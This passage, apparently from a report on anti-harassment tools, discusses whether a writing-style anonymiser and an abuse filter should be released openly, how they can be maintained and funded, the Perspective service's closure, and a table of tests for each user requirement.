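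Withholding makes the most sense for material that helps attackers much more than defenders, such as a list linking real pseudonymous accounts to names, or a program that rewords threats until a filter misses them. Nobody can take such material back once it is public. A researcher can still describe the weakness and run private tests for filter developers.

The style tool should be released openly once it has passed its safety tests. Anyone can already ask an open-weight model to rewrite a text, so withholding the tool would do little to stop harassers but would deprive the planner of a version designed and tested for her needs. The tool also changes only the wording, so a platform or the police may still be able to trace a harasser through account and connection records, whereas the planner's employer may have only her posts. The main loss is to victims who would otherwise have recognised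 an anonymous harasser's style.

A developer could publish the filter's code and model while letting each user choose private settings. Keeping some of the newest test messages secret would also help prevent abusers and other developers from tuning their work to them.

### Keeping the tool working

Developers should document for users which languages, phones and attacks they tested, how often the tool failed and what it can't protect against. Each result needs a date and a version number. Hartmann and colleagues point to EleutherAI's open evaluation software. Its contributors give a test a new version number whenever they change it in a way that affects comparisons, and they record what they changed. Users of the style tool would also need a warning if a new attack made an old version unsafe.

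Somebody has to do this work after the original grant ends. Hartmann and colleagues observe that such tools need maintenance for longer than a grant cycle lasts, and that abuse detectors need new checks as language changes. They recommend spreading the cost across several institutions, so that no single funder can end a service by leaving. They say that no durable funding model exists yet, and they don't estimate what one would cost.

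Running a tool on users' own devices avoids most server costs, but someone still has to pay for maintenance. If a full-time engineer costs $120,000 a year, one day of work a week costs $24,000 a year, not including new test messages or user support. A group of unions, victim-support organisations and universities could share that cost more easily than one laboratory could pay it alone. Dynabench, a system for testing language models, is a partial precedent, since Meta transferred it to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

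Perspective's users had much less to take over. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests about usage in February 2026, ten months before the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines. A small project can prepare for closure from the start by naming a successor, making sure the tool works without a server, and displaying the date of the tool's last successful test.

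### Tests for each requirement

The table covers both of the planner's tools. Where a row mentions only one of them, the requirement applies mainly to that tool.

| What the user needs | Test that would show it |
|---|---|
| Few false alarms | Run the filter on several weeks of ordinary messages, with abuse as rare as users find it, and report precision and false alarms per day |
| Protection without knowing the attacker's software | Test the style tool against profilers that the developer never used, including some retrained on its output |
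| Protection against persistent abusers | Give testers a copy of the filter and count the attempts they need to get a real threat through |
| The meaning survives | Ask readers who haven't seen the original what the rewritten post is complaining about |
| Works without expert help | Let untrained people install it from the public instructions, and count everyone who gives up or removes it |
| Fast enough on their own device | Time the exact released version on the oldest supported phone, with other apps open |
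| Messages and drafts stay private | Have outsiders inspect the code, monitor network traffic and check what remains on the device |
| Works across platforms and languages | Test it on a platform that supplied no training data, and report each language separately |
| Needs only data they can see | Run the whole trial on data from participants' own devices |
| Does no harm | Compare users' well-being, missed warnings and time spent on the tool with those of a control group |
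| Keeps working | Repeat the tests every few months on one fixed set of texts and one new set |
| Available and maintained | Ask an outside group to install the tool, reproduce a published result and release a repaired version without the original team |
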